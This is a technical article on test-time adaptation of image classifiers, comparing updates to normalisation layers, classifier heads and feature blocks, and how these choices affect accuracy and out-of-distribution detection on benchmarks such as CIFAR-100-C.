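# Which parameters to update at test time: normalisation layers, classifier head or last feature block

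## Test-time adaptation, out-of-distribution detection and the parts of a network

Test-time adaptation means updating a trained model during use, using only the unlabelled inputs that arrive. An image classifier's parameters, the millions of numbers that turn pixels into class scores, normally stay fixed after training. An adaptive classifier computes a loss on incoming images and adjusts some parameters to lower it. Because these images have no labels, the loss has to come from the model's own outputs or from the structure of the images. Liang, He and Tan (2023) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* that older forms of domain adaptation need the original labelled training data alongside the new data. Test-time adaptation can work without the original data, which helps where privacy rules require data such as medical images to stay in one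 place.

Whoever deploys a model has to choose which parameters to update at test time. The options are the normalisation layers, the classifier head, the last feature block, some other subset or the whole network, and the choice depends on what the updates are for.

### Two goals

Suppose a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a standard dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes, receives a blurred photograph of a bicycle. Bicycles are one of the 100 classes, so only the image's appearance makes it difficult to classify. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the relation of labels to inputs, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Updates that help with covariate shift raise accuracy. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, found that the large majority of test-time adaptation methods address this kind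 of shift.

A sharp photograph of a violin poses a different problem, because none of the 100 classes is right and the system should reject the input. Updates that help here widen the gap between the scores of known and unknown classes. A deployed model may need both abilities at once. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, give the examples of robots and online moderation, where an action based on a wrongly accepted input can be hard to reverse.

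The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) can be confusing because it has a broad and a narrow sense. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes detection as deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, and by that wording the blurred bicycle is OOD too. In the narrower sense that matters for rejection, an OOD detector should reject the violin and accept the bicycle.

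### Scores that separate known from unknown

A classifier with $C$ classes produces $C$ raw numbers, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The simplest detection score is the largest of these probabilities, $\max_k p_k$, called the maximum-softmax score. A system accepts the input if the score reaches a chosen threshold and rejects it otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced this baseline, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

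The top softmax probability is more useful for ranking inputs than for measuring confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%, because the exponential in the softmax turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. But known inputs usually scored even higher, so a threshold could separate most of them from the noise.

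Prediction entropy uses the whole set of probabilities instead of the largest one:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy of a classifier's prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log 100 \approx 4.61$ for CIFAR-100, when all classes are equally likely. High entropy suggests that the input belongs to an unknown class. Entropy can also serve as a loss, as in Tent, which updates normalisation layers to make predictions more confident. A system can use entropy to reject inputs without training on it.

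The energy score goes back to the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, defined the energy of an input, with the temperature setting at its usual value of 1, as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

and used $-E(x)$ as the score, so that higher again means more likely known. The softmax discards something that the energy keeps. Logits of (8, 2, 2) and (6, 0, 0) give identical probabilities, with a maximum of 0.995, because adding a constant to every logit cancels out in the fraction. Their negative energies are about 8.0 and 6.0. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this sort, a known-class photograph and an image of a house number, with maximum-softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

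How much the energy score improves on the maximum-softmax score varies with the network. On a classifier trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used it to cut the share of unknown-class inputs wrongly accepted from 51.04% to 33.01%, averaged over six sets of unknown images. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *AUTO*, measured this share at 83.53% with maximum softmax and 82.65% with energy. Changing the score alone left that detector nearly useless, which is part of the case for changing the network.

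### How the results are measured

Those percentages are FPR95 values. FPR95 is the share of unknown-class inputs that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs, those from trained classes.

Suppose a classifier processes 20 photographs of known classes. Eighteen score above 0.90, one scores 0.58 and one scores 0.41. A threshold of 0.58 accepts 19 of the 20, or 95%. Ten photographs of unknown classes score 0.88, 0.80, 0.71, 0.60, 0.55, 0.49, 0.44, 0.38, 0.33 and 0.30. Four reach the threshold, so FPR95 is 40%.

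AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random unknown-class input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The 20 known and 10 unknown photographs form 200 pairs, and the known photograph scores higher in 189, for an AUROC of 94.5%. The detector still lets through four in ten unknown inputs, although that AUROC sounds excellent.

If blur now lowers the score of one known photograph from 0.58 to 0.42, the threshold has to drop with it to keep 95% of the known inputs. Seven of the ten unknown inputs then pass, so FPR95 rises to 70%, while AUROC falls only to 93%. FPR95 is sensitive to the lowest-scoring known inputs, and covariate shift tends to produce low scores on known inputs.

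The third measure, ID accuracy, is the share of ID inputs that the classifier puts in the right class. Papers usually compute it as if the system rejected nothing, which overstates the accuracy of a system that has to reject inputs. Li and Shelhamer ran Tent on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with corrupted house numbers. Tent classified 85.26% of the photographs correctly when the threshold was set for accuracy alone, but 70.19% when it was set to best balance accuracy against rejection. At the second threshold, the system still rejected only 59.79% of the house numbers.

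An experiment in the appendix of *AUTO* shows how much the two goals can differ. Yang and colleagues compared an unadapted ResNet-34, Tent, and their own method, AUTO, which updates the last feature block to make predictions on suspected unknown inputs less confident. They tested all three on clean CIFAR-100 images and on CIFAR-100-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to the same images. Both tests also included images from unknown classes.

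| Known-class images | Method | ID accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Unadapted | 77.51% | 83.53% | 74.34% |
| Clean | Tent | 67.01% | 86.32% | 68.29% |
| Clean | AUTO | 77.16% | 13.29% | 96.91% |
| Corrupted | Unadapted | 20.49% | 92.75% | 54.25% |
| Corrupted | Tent | 59.45% | 90.05% | 61.15% |
| Corrupted | AUTO | 19.91% | 100.00% | 3.20% |

Tent nearly tripled accuracy under corruption but did harm on clean images, while AUTO helped on clean images and did harm under corruption. AUTO's AUROC of 3.20% is far below chance. Corrupted images of known classes almost always scored lower than unknown ones, so AUTO had learned to reject images like the blurred bicycle in the running example.

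These results call for caution because Yang and colleagues label the unknown images as Places365, a set of scene photographs, but the clean-image figures for the unadapted model and for AUTO match their averages over six data sets. For Places365 alone, they elsewhere report an FPR95 of 80.81% without adaptation and 52.35% with AUTO, which is a real gain but much smaller than the one in this experiment. The comparison also doesn't establish which layers to update, because Tent and AUTO use different losses as well as updating different parameters.

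### Keeping the changes or throwing them away

An update can outlive the input that caused it. Write $\theta_0$ for the parameters at the end of training, $x_t$ for the input at step $t$, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. In online updating each step starts from the result of the last:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \nabla L(x_t; \theta_{t-1})$$

In episodic updating every step starts again from the trained model, and the system discards the result after use:

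$$\theta_t = \theta_0 - \eta \nabla L(x_t; \theta_0)$$

If a lens stays dirty all day, online updating lets the network apply what it learned from each blurred photograph to the next, whereas with episodic updating it has to adapt to the blur from scratch every time. But online updating also preserves mistakes. A loss that rewards confidence may push the network to call a violin a bicycle, and with online updating that error carries over into the classification of every later image, whereas episodic updating confines it to the violin.

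Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that how long a change lasts is separate from how many images are used to compute it. AUTO processes one image at a time and keeps its changes. Tent computes each update from a batch of images, and its users can keep the update or reset the model.

Usage varies here as well. Li and Shelhamer call their CIFAR-10 tests episodic because they reset the model between types of corruption. Within each type, changes to the model accumulate over thousands of images, so by the definitions above the tests are online with occasional resets.

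### A ResNet-34 from input to class scores

Much of the evidence on which parameters to update comes from one network design, the ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. The 34-layer version has a stem, four feature blocks and a classifier head.

The stem is a convolution, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. Each filter responds wherever a certain local pattern occurs, and its responses form one map, or channel. The original stem has 64 filters of 7×7 pixels that move two pixels at a time, which suits photographs 224 pixels wide. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so versions for small images, such as the one in *A Cross-Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2022), begin with 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time and keep the full resolution.

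The four feature blocks come next and contain 3, 4, 6 and 3 pairs of 3×3 convolutions. (A feature block here is a whole group of pairs, whereas He and colleagues call a single pair a "building block".) A shortcut around each pair adds its input to its output, so the pair only has to learn a correction. At the start of blocks 2, 3 and 4, the maps halve in width and height and the number of channels doubles. After block 4, the network averages each of the 512 channels into a single number. The classifier head, a linear layer, multiplies these 512 features by a table of weights and adds a constant for each class, giving 100 logits. One convolution in the stem, 32 in the blocks and the head make up the 34 layers in the network's name.

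Batch-normalisation layers run through the whole network, one after each convolution. For every channel, such a layer subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$:

$$y = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean and variance are the normalisation statistics, which the layer estimates from data. The scale and shift are the affine parameters, which training sets by gradient descent. A system can therefore refresh the statistics on new images without computing any gradient at all.

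The parameter counts follow from the layout. A convolution with $k \times k$ filters from $a$ channels to $b$ channels has $k^2ab$ weights. Block 4 begins with a convolution from 256 to 512 channels (3 × 3 × 256 × 512 = 1,179,648 weights) and continues with five from 512 to 512 (2,359,296 each). A 1×1 convolution on the first shortcut, needed to match the number of channels, adds 131,072. Seven normalisation layers with 512 scales and 512 shifts each add 7,168. The sum is 13,114,368. The same arithmetic for the other parts, with a single 3×3 convolution as the stem, gives:

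| Part | Channels | Map size | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | 64 | 32×32 | 1,856 | 0.01% |
| Block 1 | 64 | 32×32 | 221,952 | 1.0% |
| Block 2 | 128 | 16×16 | 1,116,416 | 5.2% |
| Block 3 | 256 | 8×8 | 6,822,400 | 32.0% |
| Block 4 | 512 | 4×4 | 13,114,368 | 61.5% |
| Classifier head | – | – | 51,300 | 0.24% |
| Total | | | 21,328,292 | 100% |

PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, lists 21,797,672 parameters for the 1,000-class ResNet-34. Replacing the larger stem convolution (9,408 weights) with the smaller one (1,728), and the 1,000-class head (513,000) with the 100-class one (51,300), gives the same total as here, 21,328,292.

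The affine parameters have no separate row because they are part of the stem and the blocks. The 36 normalisation layers have 8,512 channels in total, with two affine parameters per channel, which makes 17,024 parameters, or 0.08% of the network. A method that updates all of block 4 also changes 7,168 of these parameters unless it explicitly freezes them.

The share of parameters also differs from the share of computation. Block 4 holds 61.5% of the parameters but performs only about 18% of the multiplications needed to classify one CIFAR image, because its filters slide over maps of just 4×4 positions. The affine parameters are few, but they extend back to the stem, so computing gradients for the earliest of them requires backpropagating through every block.

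## Why only part of the network is updated

Gradient descent adjusts all of a classifier's parameters during training, but *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons not to adjust them all at test time. The first is that the training data is no longer available and the weights are the only remaining record of it, so changing them freely could make the model drift from what it learned. The second is that the network's output depends nonlinearly on millions of weights, which makes optimising all of them "too sensitive and inefficient" during use.

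Tent updates only the affine parameters of the normalisation layers, which are few and have a linear effect on the features they scale and shift.

Yang and colleagues cite Tent for "the partial updating principle" when they explain why AUTO updates only the last feature block. But that block holds most of a ResNet-34's parameters, while the affine parameters that Tent updates make up less than a thousandth of the network's total, so the two methods can't be following the principle in the same sense.

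### A weak and a strong version

The weak version of the principle is to update some parameters and freeze the rest. The strong version is to update only a small number of parameters that act linearly on the features. AUTO satisfies only the weak version, because most of the parameters it changes are in stacked convolutions with nonlinear functions between them.

The argument about preserving the record of the training data gives some support to both versions, since every frozen weight keeps its trained value. The argument about sensitivity supports only the strong version, because there is little reason to expect 13 million nonlinear parameters to be much easier to optimise than 21 million. The case for AUTO's choice therefore has to rest on experiments with AUTO rather than on Tent's reasoning.

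Even Tent's updates have a linear effect only within the layer being updated. Doubling a scale in the stem doubles that part of the stem's normalised output, but the later layers are nonlinear, so the class scores may change in a complicated way.

### The update with a mask

Partial updating adds one factor, a mask $m$, to the online update:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \, m \odot \nabla L(x_t; \theta_{t-1})$$

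The mask has one entry for each parameter, 1 if the parameter may change and 0 if it stays frozen, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose three parameters have the values (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the proposed step is (−0.1, 0.3, 0.2). With the mask (1, 0, 0), the new values are (1.9, −1.0, 0.5). Updating the whole network uses a mask of all ones.

A frozen weight can become less useful when other parameters are updated. If an update reduces the scale of one stem channel to zero, that channel gives the same output for every image. Filters in later layers that relied on it then get no information about the image from that channel, even though their own weights have not changed.

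One reason to update only part of the network is to limit forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model gained in training. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that adapt to a sequence of changing conditions, describes forgetting as the major drawback of updating all the parameters. A system can save its original weights and restore them later, but without labels it is hard to tell when to do so.

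Freezing some of the network's blocks doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. Even with these blocks frozen, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 77.51% to 65.92% when Yang and colleagues trained AUTO only to be less confident on suspected unknown inputs. Adding a second loss, computed on one stored example of each known class, brought accuracy back to 77.55%.

Some methods apply a mask after the step instead. CoTTA, a method from 2022 that the continual-adaptation survey describes, updates the network and then resets a random selection of weights to their trained values:

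$$\theta_t \leftarrow m \odot \theta_0 + (1-m) \odot \theta_t$$

Here a 1 in the mask resets the weight to its original value. Every weight can adapt for a while, but none is likely to drift for long. A later method, PETAL, estimates how much each weight matters to the model's predictions and resets those that matter least, instead of choosing weights at random.

Unreliable feedback is another reason to limit the update. Suppose a classifier gives a blurred bicycle a 60% probability of being a motorcycle and 40% of being a bicycle. Entropy minimisation pushes it towards "motorcycle". Raising that probability to 90% would lower the entropy from 0.67 to 0.33 nats but make the mistake worse. Updating more parameters gives the network more ways to become confident in wrong answers.

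The best choice of parameters to update may change when some true labels are available. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) studies systems that can request a limited number of labels. Its method updates only normalisation parameters on unlabelled batches, but also updates the classifier head when a label arrives. In tests with a single labelled image, using the label to update only the head gave the most stable results. The paper suggests that supervised updates to deeper layers can distort the features learned in training.

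The third reason is that the system usually sees each image only once, and has to make its prediction before it can learn from that image. *Improving Test-Time Adaptation via Shift-agnostic Weight Regularization and Nearest Source Prototypes* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, ECCV 2022) measured how restrictive this is by updating all layers of a ResNet-50 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images using the true labels. The error was 38.27% on the first pass, against 60.35% without adaptation. It fell to 7.41% on the second pass and 0.86% on the third, but by then the network was being tested on images whose labels it had already learned. A single pass therefore limits what even correct labels can achieve, and leaves little time to correct a bad update.

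### Tent's own tests of larger updates

Wang and colleagues also tried updating other parameters with the same entropy loss. Updating the full network never improved on the unadapted model. Updating only the last layer could improve performance at first, but further optimisation made it worse. The passage describing these tests gives no error rates or learning rates, so it is hard to judge how thoroughly they tuned the alternatives.

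The same paper contains an important exception. VisDA-C is a test of object recognition in which a model trains on images rendered from 3D models and then has to classify real photographs into 12 classes. Wang and colleagues used a ResNet-50:

| Parameters updated on VisDA-C | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 56.1% |
| Normalisation layers | 45.6% |
| Everything except the final classifier | 39.6% |

Updating almost all the parameters worked better here. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger shift between rendered images and photographs. They took the choice of parameters from SHOT, an earlier adaptation method that also keeps the classifier fixed.

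This result also shows that the weak version of the principle rules out very little. A linear head from the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 to 12 classes has 24,588 parameters, about 0.1% of the network, and freezing only those counts as partial updating. Which 0.1% is frozen may still matter a great deal, because a fixed head forces the adapted features to remain compatible with the original class boundaries. Wang and colleagues didn't report a VisDA-C result with the head also updated, so we can't tell from their results how much the freezing contributed.

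The Tent paper leaves open which parameters to update. They should be "both expressive and reliable", and which ones qualify may depend on the loss.

### Sensitivity to the learning rate

Choi and colleagues provide evidence that full updating fails partly because of the step size. They adapted a ResNet-50 to corrupted CIFAR-100 images with a loss that minimises entropy and discourages the model from putting every image in the same few classes.

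| Parameters updated | Learning rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.35% |
| All | 0.001 | 75.70% |
| All | 0.0001 | 39.44% |
| All, with a penalty on changes to each layer | 0.001 | 37.76% |

Adaptation made performance much worse at the higher learning rate, but at the lower one it removed about a third of the errors and did as well as Tent, which reached 39.54% on the same network. Entropy minimisation alone reached 39.81% when Choi and colleagues updated all layers at the lower rate, so the extra term in the loss isn't responsible for this result.

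Choi and colleagues found that updating the full network can help, whereas Tent found that it never does. Tent normally used a learning rate of 0.001 on CIFAR images, the same rate at which full updating failed for Choi and colleagues. If Tent kept that rate for the full network, it could explain the difference, although the two papers also used different networks. It is safer to conclude that full updating can work but is sensitive to the learning rate. A tenfold change in the rate was enough to make it harmful rather than useful, and a deployed system has no labels with which to choose the rate.

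The last row of the table shows a compromise between freezing and updating. Before deployment, Choi and colleagues took training images and made altered copies with distorted colours and blur. For each layer they compared the gradient on the original image with the gradient on the copy. If the gradients pointed in similar directions, they treated the layer as insensitive to the shift and gave it a high penalty $w_l$. They then added this term to the loss:

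$$\lambda \sum_l w_l \, \lVert \theta_l - \theta_l^* \rVert^2$$

where $\theta_l$ holds the parameters of layer $l$, $\theta_l^*$ their values at the previous step, and $\lambda$ the overall strength of the penalty. The weights $w_l$ run from 0 to 1 and work like a soft mask, under which some layers move freely and others only slightly. This made the higher learning rate usable. The method needs access to training data before deployment, however, and its penalties rest on the assumption that colour changes and blur are a fair imitation of the shifts to come.

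### Adding new parameters

Another way to protect the trained weights is to freeze all of them and insert new ones. In *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that nobody agreed on which existing parameters to update, and that trying every combination in a large network was impractical. They added a small adaptive block after each of the four feature blocks of a ResNet-18. The new blocks scale and shift the features and set negative values to zero. The scales start at one and the shifts at zero, so the new blocks don't change the network's behaviour at first.

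Chen and colleagues tested this on PACS, a set of 9,991 images in seven classes and four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. The model was trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. All four versions below started from the same trained model, and those that adapted used the same loss, which is lower when an image and an altered version of it have similar features.

| Parameters updated on PACS | Average accuracy |
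|---|---|
| None | 82.8% |
| Whole feature extractor | 83.0% |
| Normalisation layers | 82.4% |
| Added blocks | 83.8% |

The added blocks performed best, but they beat no adaptation by only one percentage point. Their advantage also seems to depend on the loss. Entropy minimisation raised the accuracy of a more basic model from 81.4% to 82.4% with the added blocks, and to 82.3% with Tent's normalisation layers.

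In *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation*, Kim, Han and Hwang (2025) similarly place small convolutional layers alongside the early part of the network. To test what to update separately from how to update it, they keep each method's loss but update the new layers instead of the normalisation layers. With Tent's loss and batches of only four corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this change reduced the error from 51.36% to 29.11%. The unadapted network had an error of 43.52%, so adaptation hurt when it updated the normalisation layers and helped when it updated the new layers.

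That large gain reflects Tent's trouble with tiny batches as much as the new layers. With ROID, a later method that also updates normalisation layers but copes better with small batches, the same change lowered the error only from 29.91% to 29.87%. On corrupted ImageNet photographs in batches of 16, Tent did better updating a ResNet-50's normalisation layers (63.61% error) than the added layers (71.04%).

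### Partial updating in current research

In their 2026 survey, Niu and colleagues sort methods by whether they change the input, a small part of the existing parameters, newly added parameters, most or all of the network, or an external memory. They split partial updates into those that adapt normalisation layers and those that select other channels, layers or individual parameters. SHOT, which has the best VisDA-C result reported in the Tent paper, belongs with the methods that update most of the network. AUTO, which updates the last block, is harder to place because that block is a chosen subset of the parameters but hardly a small one.

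The strong version of the principle remains a common default. In the experiments of *The Golden Subspace* (2026), every method updates only the scales and shifts of normalisation layers, with one step per batch. This allows a fair comparison of the methods' other features, but it can't show whether any method would do better by updating different parameters.

Other work relaxes the restriction slightly. Tent's scales and shifts treat each channel separately, so they can't directly correct a change in how channels relate to one another. *MixTTA* (2026) proposes low-rank mixing across channels. For 512 channels, a full matrix of mixing weights would have 262,144 entries, but a rank-4 matrix, stored as the product of two thin matrices, needs only 4,096. Such updates can stay small and linear while allowing corrections that Tent can't make.

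Niu and colleagues recommend the smallest update that can capture the expected shift. This is sensible, but whoever deploys the model has to predict the shift. Updating only the normalisation layers matched full updating on corrupted CIFAR-100 images but left six percentage points of avoidable error on VisDA-C.

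## Updating the normalisation layers

A batch-normalisation layer can be updated at test time by re-estimating its mean and variance on the test images, or by learning new scales and shifts through gradient descent. Tent does both. Papers often describe the two as one update, but the new mean and variance account for most of Tent's gain in accuracy and for some of its worst failures.

### Statistics and affine parameters

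Take a batch of $N$ images whose feature maps at some layer have height $H$ and width $W$. The statistics of channel $c$ are

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} x_{nchw}, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} (x_{nchw} - \mu_c)^2$$

During training, a batch normalisation layer standardises each batch with that batch's own statistics and keeps a running average of them. An unadapted network uses the running averages at test time, so its output for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. A network that re-estimates its statistics uses those of the current test batch. If fog halves a channel's standard deviation, dividing by the new value restores the range that the later layers were trained on.

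For the affine parameters, write $\hat{x}$ for a standardised feature, $y$ for the layer's output and $L$ for the loss. The chain rule gives, for each channel,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma_c} = \sum_{n,h,w} \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_{nchw}}\, \hat{x}_{nchw}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_c} = \sum_{n,h,w} \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_{nchw}}$$

Every image in the batch contributes to both sums, so one step changes how the network treats all later images.

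For any single batch, a change of statistics is equivalent to a change of scale and shift. If the statistics go from $(\mu, \sigma)$ to $(\mu', \sigma')$, then

$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu'}{\sigma'} + \beta = \frac{\gamma\sigma}{\sigma'} \cdot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta + \frac{\gamma(\mu-\mu')}{\sigma'}$$

The two operations can therefore produce the same functions. However, re-estimation gives every channel a mean of zero and a variance of one, whether or not that helps to classify the images, whereas gradient descent adjusts the scales and shifts to lower the loss. The re-estimated statistics also last for only one batch, while changes to the scales and shifts accumulate.

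### Tent step by step

Wang and colleagues combine the two operations as follows:

1. Before the first batch, discard the stored statistics and freeze everything except the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers.
2. Pass a batch through the network. Each layer computes its statistics from the features that reach it, which the earlier layers have already standardised afresh.
3. Output the predictions.
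4. Compute the average entropy of these predictions.
5. Backpropagate, and take one gradient step on the scales and shifts.
6. Use the new scales and shifts for the next batch.

Re-estimating the normalisation statistics on a batch helps predictions for that same batch, but the gradient step computed from it only helps later batches. Tent's predictions on the first batch are therefore identical to those of a network that only re-estimates its statistics.

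Wang and colleagues used batches of 128 images for CIFAR and 64 for ImageNet. Batches help with the loss as well as the normalisation statistics. The entropy of a single prediction can be minimised trivially by giving all the probability to the leading class. Sharing the scales and shifts across many images makes this harder, because a change that suits one image also affects the others. The trivial solution is still possible, since the average entropy is also zero when the network assigns every image to the same class with probability 1.

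### How much each operation contributes

Wang and colleagues reported these error rates in 2020:

| Test | Unadapted | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| ImageNet-C | – | 49.9% | 44.0% |

The CIFAR figures are for the most severe corruptions, and the network could adapt to the whole test set before making its final predictions. The ImageNet-C figures average over all severities, and the network had to make its predictions while it was still adapting. On CIFAR-100-C, the new statistics alone account for 24.6 of the 29.9 percentage points of error that Tent removed.

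Tent's gradient step affects features differently from re-estimating the normalisation statistics. When Wang and colleagues compared features with and without Gaussian noise, re-estimation moved the noisy features back towards the clean ones. Tent moved them further from the clean features but closer to those of a network that had adapted using the true labels. Tent's updates also carry over to new images. On CIFAR-100-C, the error was about the same whether the network adapted to the test images or to an equal number of other images with the same corruptions.

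Neither operation helps with some shifts. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 were built by repeating the collection procedures of the original test sets, yet unadapted networks make more errors on them. Tent brought no improvement on either. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

A more detailed comparison comes from Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*. They tested a wide residual network on CIFAR-10-C, separately for each of 15 corruptions at five severities, with batches of 200 and a fresh copy of the model for each of the 75 conditions. These are the accuracies:

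| Condition | Unadapted | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 | 86.90% | 90.37% | 90.87% |
| Severity 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 87.55% |
| Severity 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 81.42% |
| Impulse noise, severity 5 | 27.08% | 63.73% | 66.96% |

Averaged over all conditions, new statistics gained 12.17 points and Tent gained 13.29, so more than nine tenths of Tent's gain needed no gradient. Guha Majumdar and Saha warn that the confidence intervals of the two gains overlap, but this is a weak reason to doubt that Tent is better, because both methods were tested on the same 75 conditions and Tent had the higher average at every severity. A confidence interval for the difference between the two gains would show whether Tent is better.

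The averages also don't show that new statistics lowered accuracy in seven of the 75 conditions and Tent in six. All of these were mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast or focus in which the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. At the mildest brightness change, new statistics lowered accuracy by 0.79 points and Tent by 1.14. A likely reason is that the new statistics come from only 200 images, which makes them noisier than the stored ones, which come from the whole training set. When the shift is small, there is little to correct, so the added noise can outweigh the benefit.

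The same study tested EATA, a later method that updates the same parameters as Tent but skips images with uncertain or repetitive predictions. EATA gained 12.25 points, and its accuracy differed by an average of only 0.09 points from using new statistics alone. In this reimplementation, the filter and a penalty on forgetting left the gradient updates with almost no effect on accuracy. Attributing an improvement over an unadapted batch-normalised network to a method's loss therefore requires a statistics-only baseline.

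### A batch that mixes known and unknown inputs

So far every test image has belonged to a known class. Images from unknown classes create a further problem because they contribute to the statistics the layer uses to standardise the rest of the batch.

For example, a channel might have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training data. In a test batch, half the values come from known inputs and centre on 2, while the other half come from unknown inputs and centre on 8, each with a standard deviation of 1. Normalising with the stored training statistics centres the known group on 0 and the unknown group on 6. The whole batch has a mean of 5 and a variance of $1 + 3^2 = 10$, so its standard deviation is about 3.16. Normalising with these batch statistics instead centres the groups on −0.95 and +0.95.

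Re-estimation shrinks the distance between the groups and the spread within each group by the same factor, so they remain six standard deviations apart in this channel. A new classifier trained on the channel could tell them apart as easily as before.

However, the later layers are frozen, and they were trained on values that, for known inputs, had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that the scale is 1, the shift is 0 and the next operation sets negative values to zero, as is usual. With the stored statistics, about half of the values for known inputs are positive and pass through. With the new statistics, such a value is positive only if it lies more than three standard deviations above the mean for known inputs, so only about one in a thousand passes through. Unknown inputs now have values around 0.95, which were ordinary for known inputs in training.

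How far the inputs move depends on the make-up of the batch:

| Share of unknown inputs | Mean | Deviation | Known inputs centred on | Unknown inputs centred on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| One quarter | 3.5 | 2.78 | −0.54 | 1.62 |
| Half | 5 | 3.16 | −0.95 | 0.95 |
| Three quarters | 6.5 | 2.78 | −1.62 | 0.54 |
| All | 8 | 1 | – | 0 |

The same photograph of a bicycle can get different class scores depending on what else is in its batch. In the last row, where unknown inputs are in a batch of their own, their mean and deviation are exactly the same as those of known inputs. The average level of this channel therefore no longer distinguishes the two kinds when they arrive in separate batches.

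The stored statistics leave unknown inputs at a conspicuous 6, but that doesn't make them ideal for detection. The maximum-softmax and energy scores don't measure how unusual a feature is, and an extreme feature can produce a large logit for some class. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) examined the final features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For known inputs, the average activation was nearly the same in every unit. Photographs of unknown classes from the iNaturalist collection produced sharp peaks in some units, and the network was often overconfident about these photographs. Capping every activation at a fixed limit reduced FPR95 with the energy score from 55.72% to 20.38% on them.

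*Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) attributes the activation peaks to batch normalisation. Statistics from known data don't fit unknown inputs, and applying them anyway "can trigger abnormally high unit activations". The paper argues that batch normalisation helps classify known inputs but makes unknown ones harder to detect. As a thought experiment, it standardises the unknown inputs with their own true statistics, but it rejects this as a practical method because it requires a batch of inputs already identified as unknown.

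Re-estimating the statistics on a batch of known and unknown inputs incidentally achieves part of this correction by reducing the extreme activations of unknown inputs, which may make predictions on them less overconfident. But it also shifts the activations of known inputs, whose scores determine the threshold, so detection could improve or worsen. Tent's gradient step then makes predictions more confident for both groups.

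Li and Shelhamer measured how batch composition affects the accuracy of a batch-normalised ResNet-50, using corrupted ImageNet photographs (known images) and corrupted images of other classes (unknown images). They either mixed the two kinds within each batch or put whole batches of unknown images between the known ones. They concluded that performance is much more sensitive to mixing, but their figures give this limited support when the overall share of unknown images is equal. OSTTA, which adds a filter for unknown inputs to Tent, classified 38.3% of known images correctly when half of every batch was unknown, and 37.8% when known and unknown batches alternated. When three quarters of the images were unknown, it scored 35.0% and 35.1% respectively. The differences are equally small for UniEnt, another method with a filter. The amount of unknown data seems to matter more than its arrangement,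 at least for these two methods.

### Small batches, ordered streams and mixed shifts

Even when every input belongs to a known class, the normalisation statistics must be estimated from enough images. In the last block of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR images, each channel has a 4×4 map, so a batch of 128 images provides 2,048 values for each mean and variance. A single image provides 16, all from the same scene.

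Mounsaveng, Chiaroni and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation*, ran Tent on a batch-normalised ResNet-50 with corrupted ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was stable down to batches of about 32 images, then dropped sharply, reaching 5.53% with batches of two and 0.14% with single images. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

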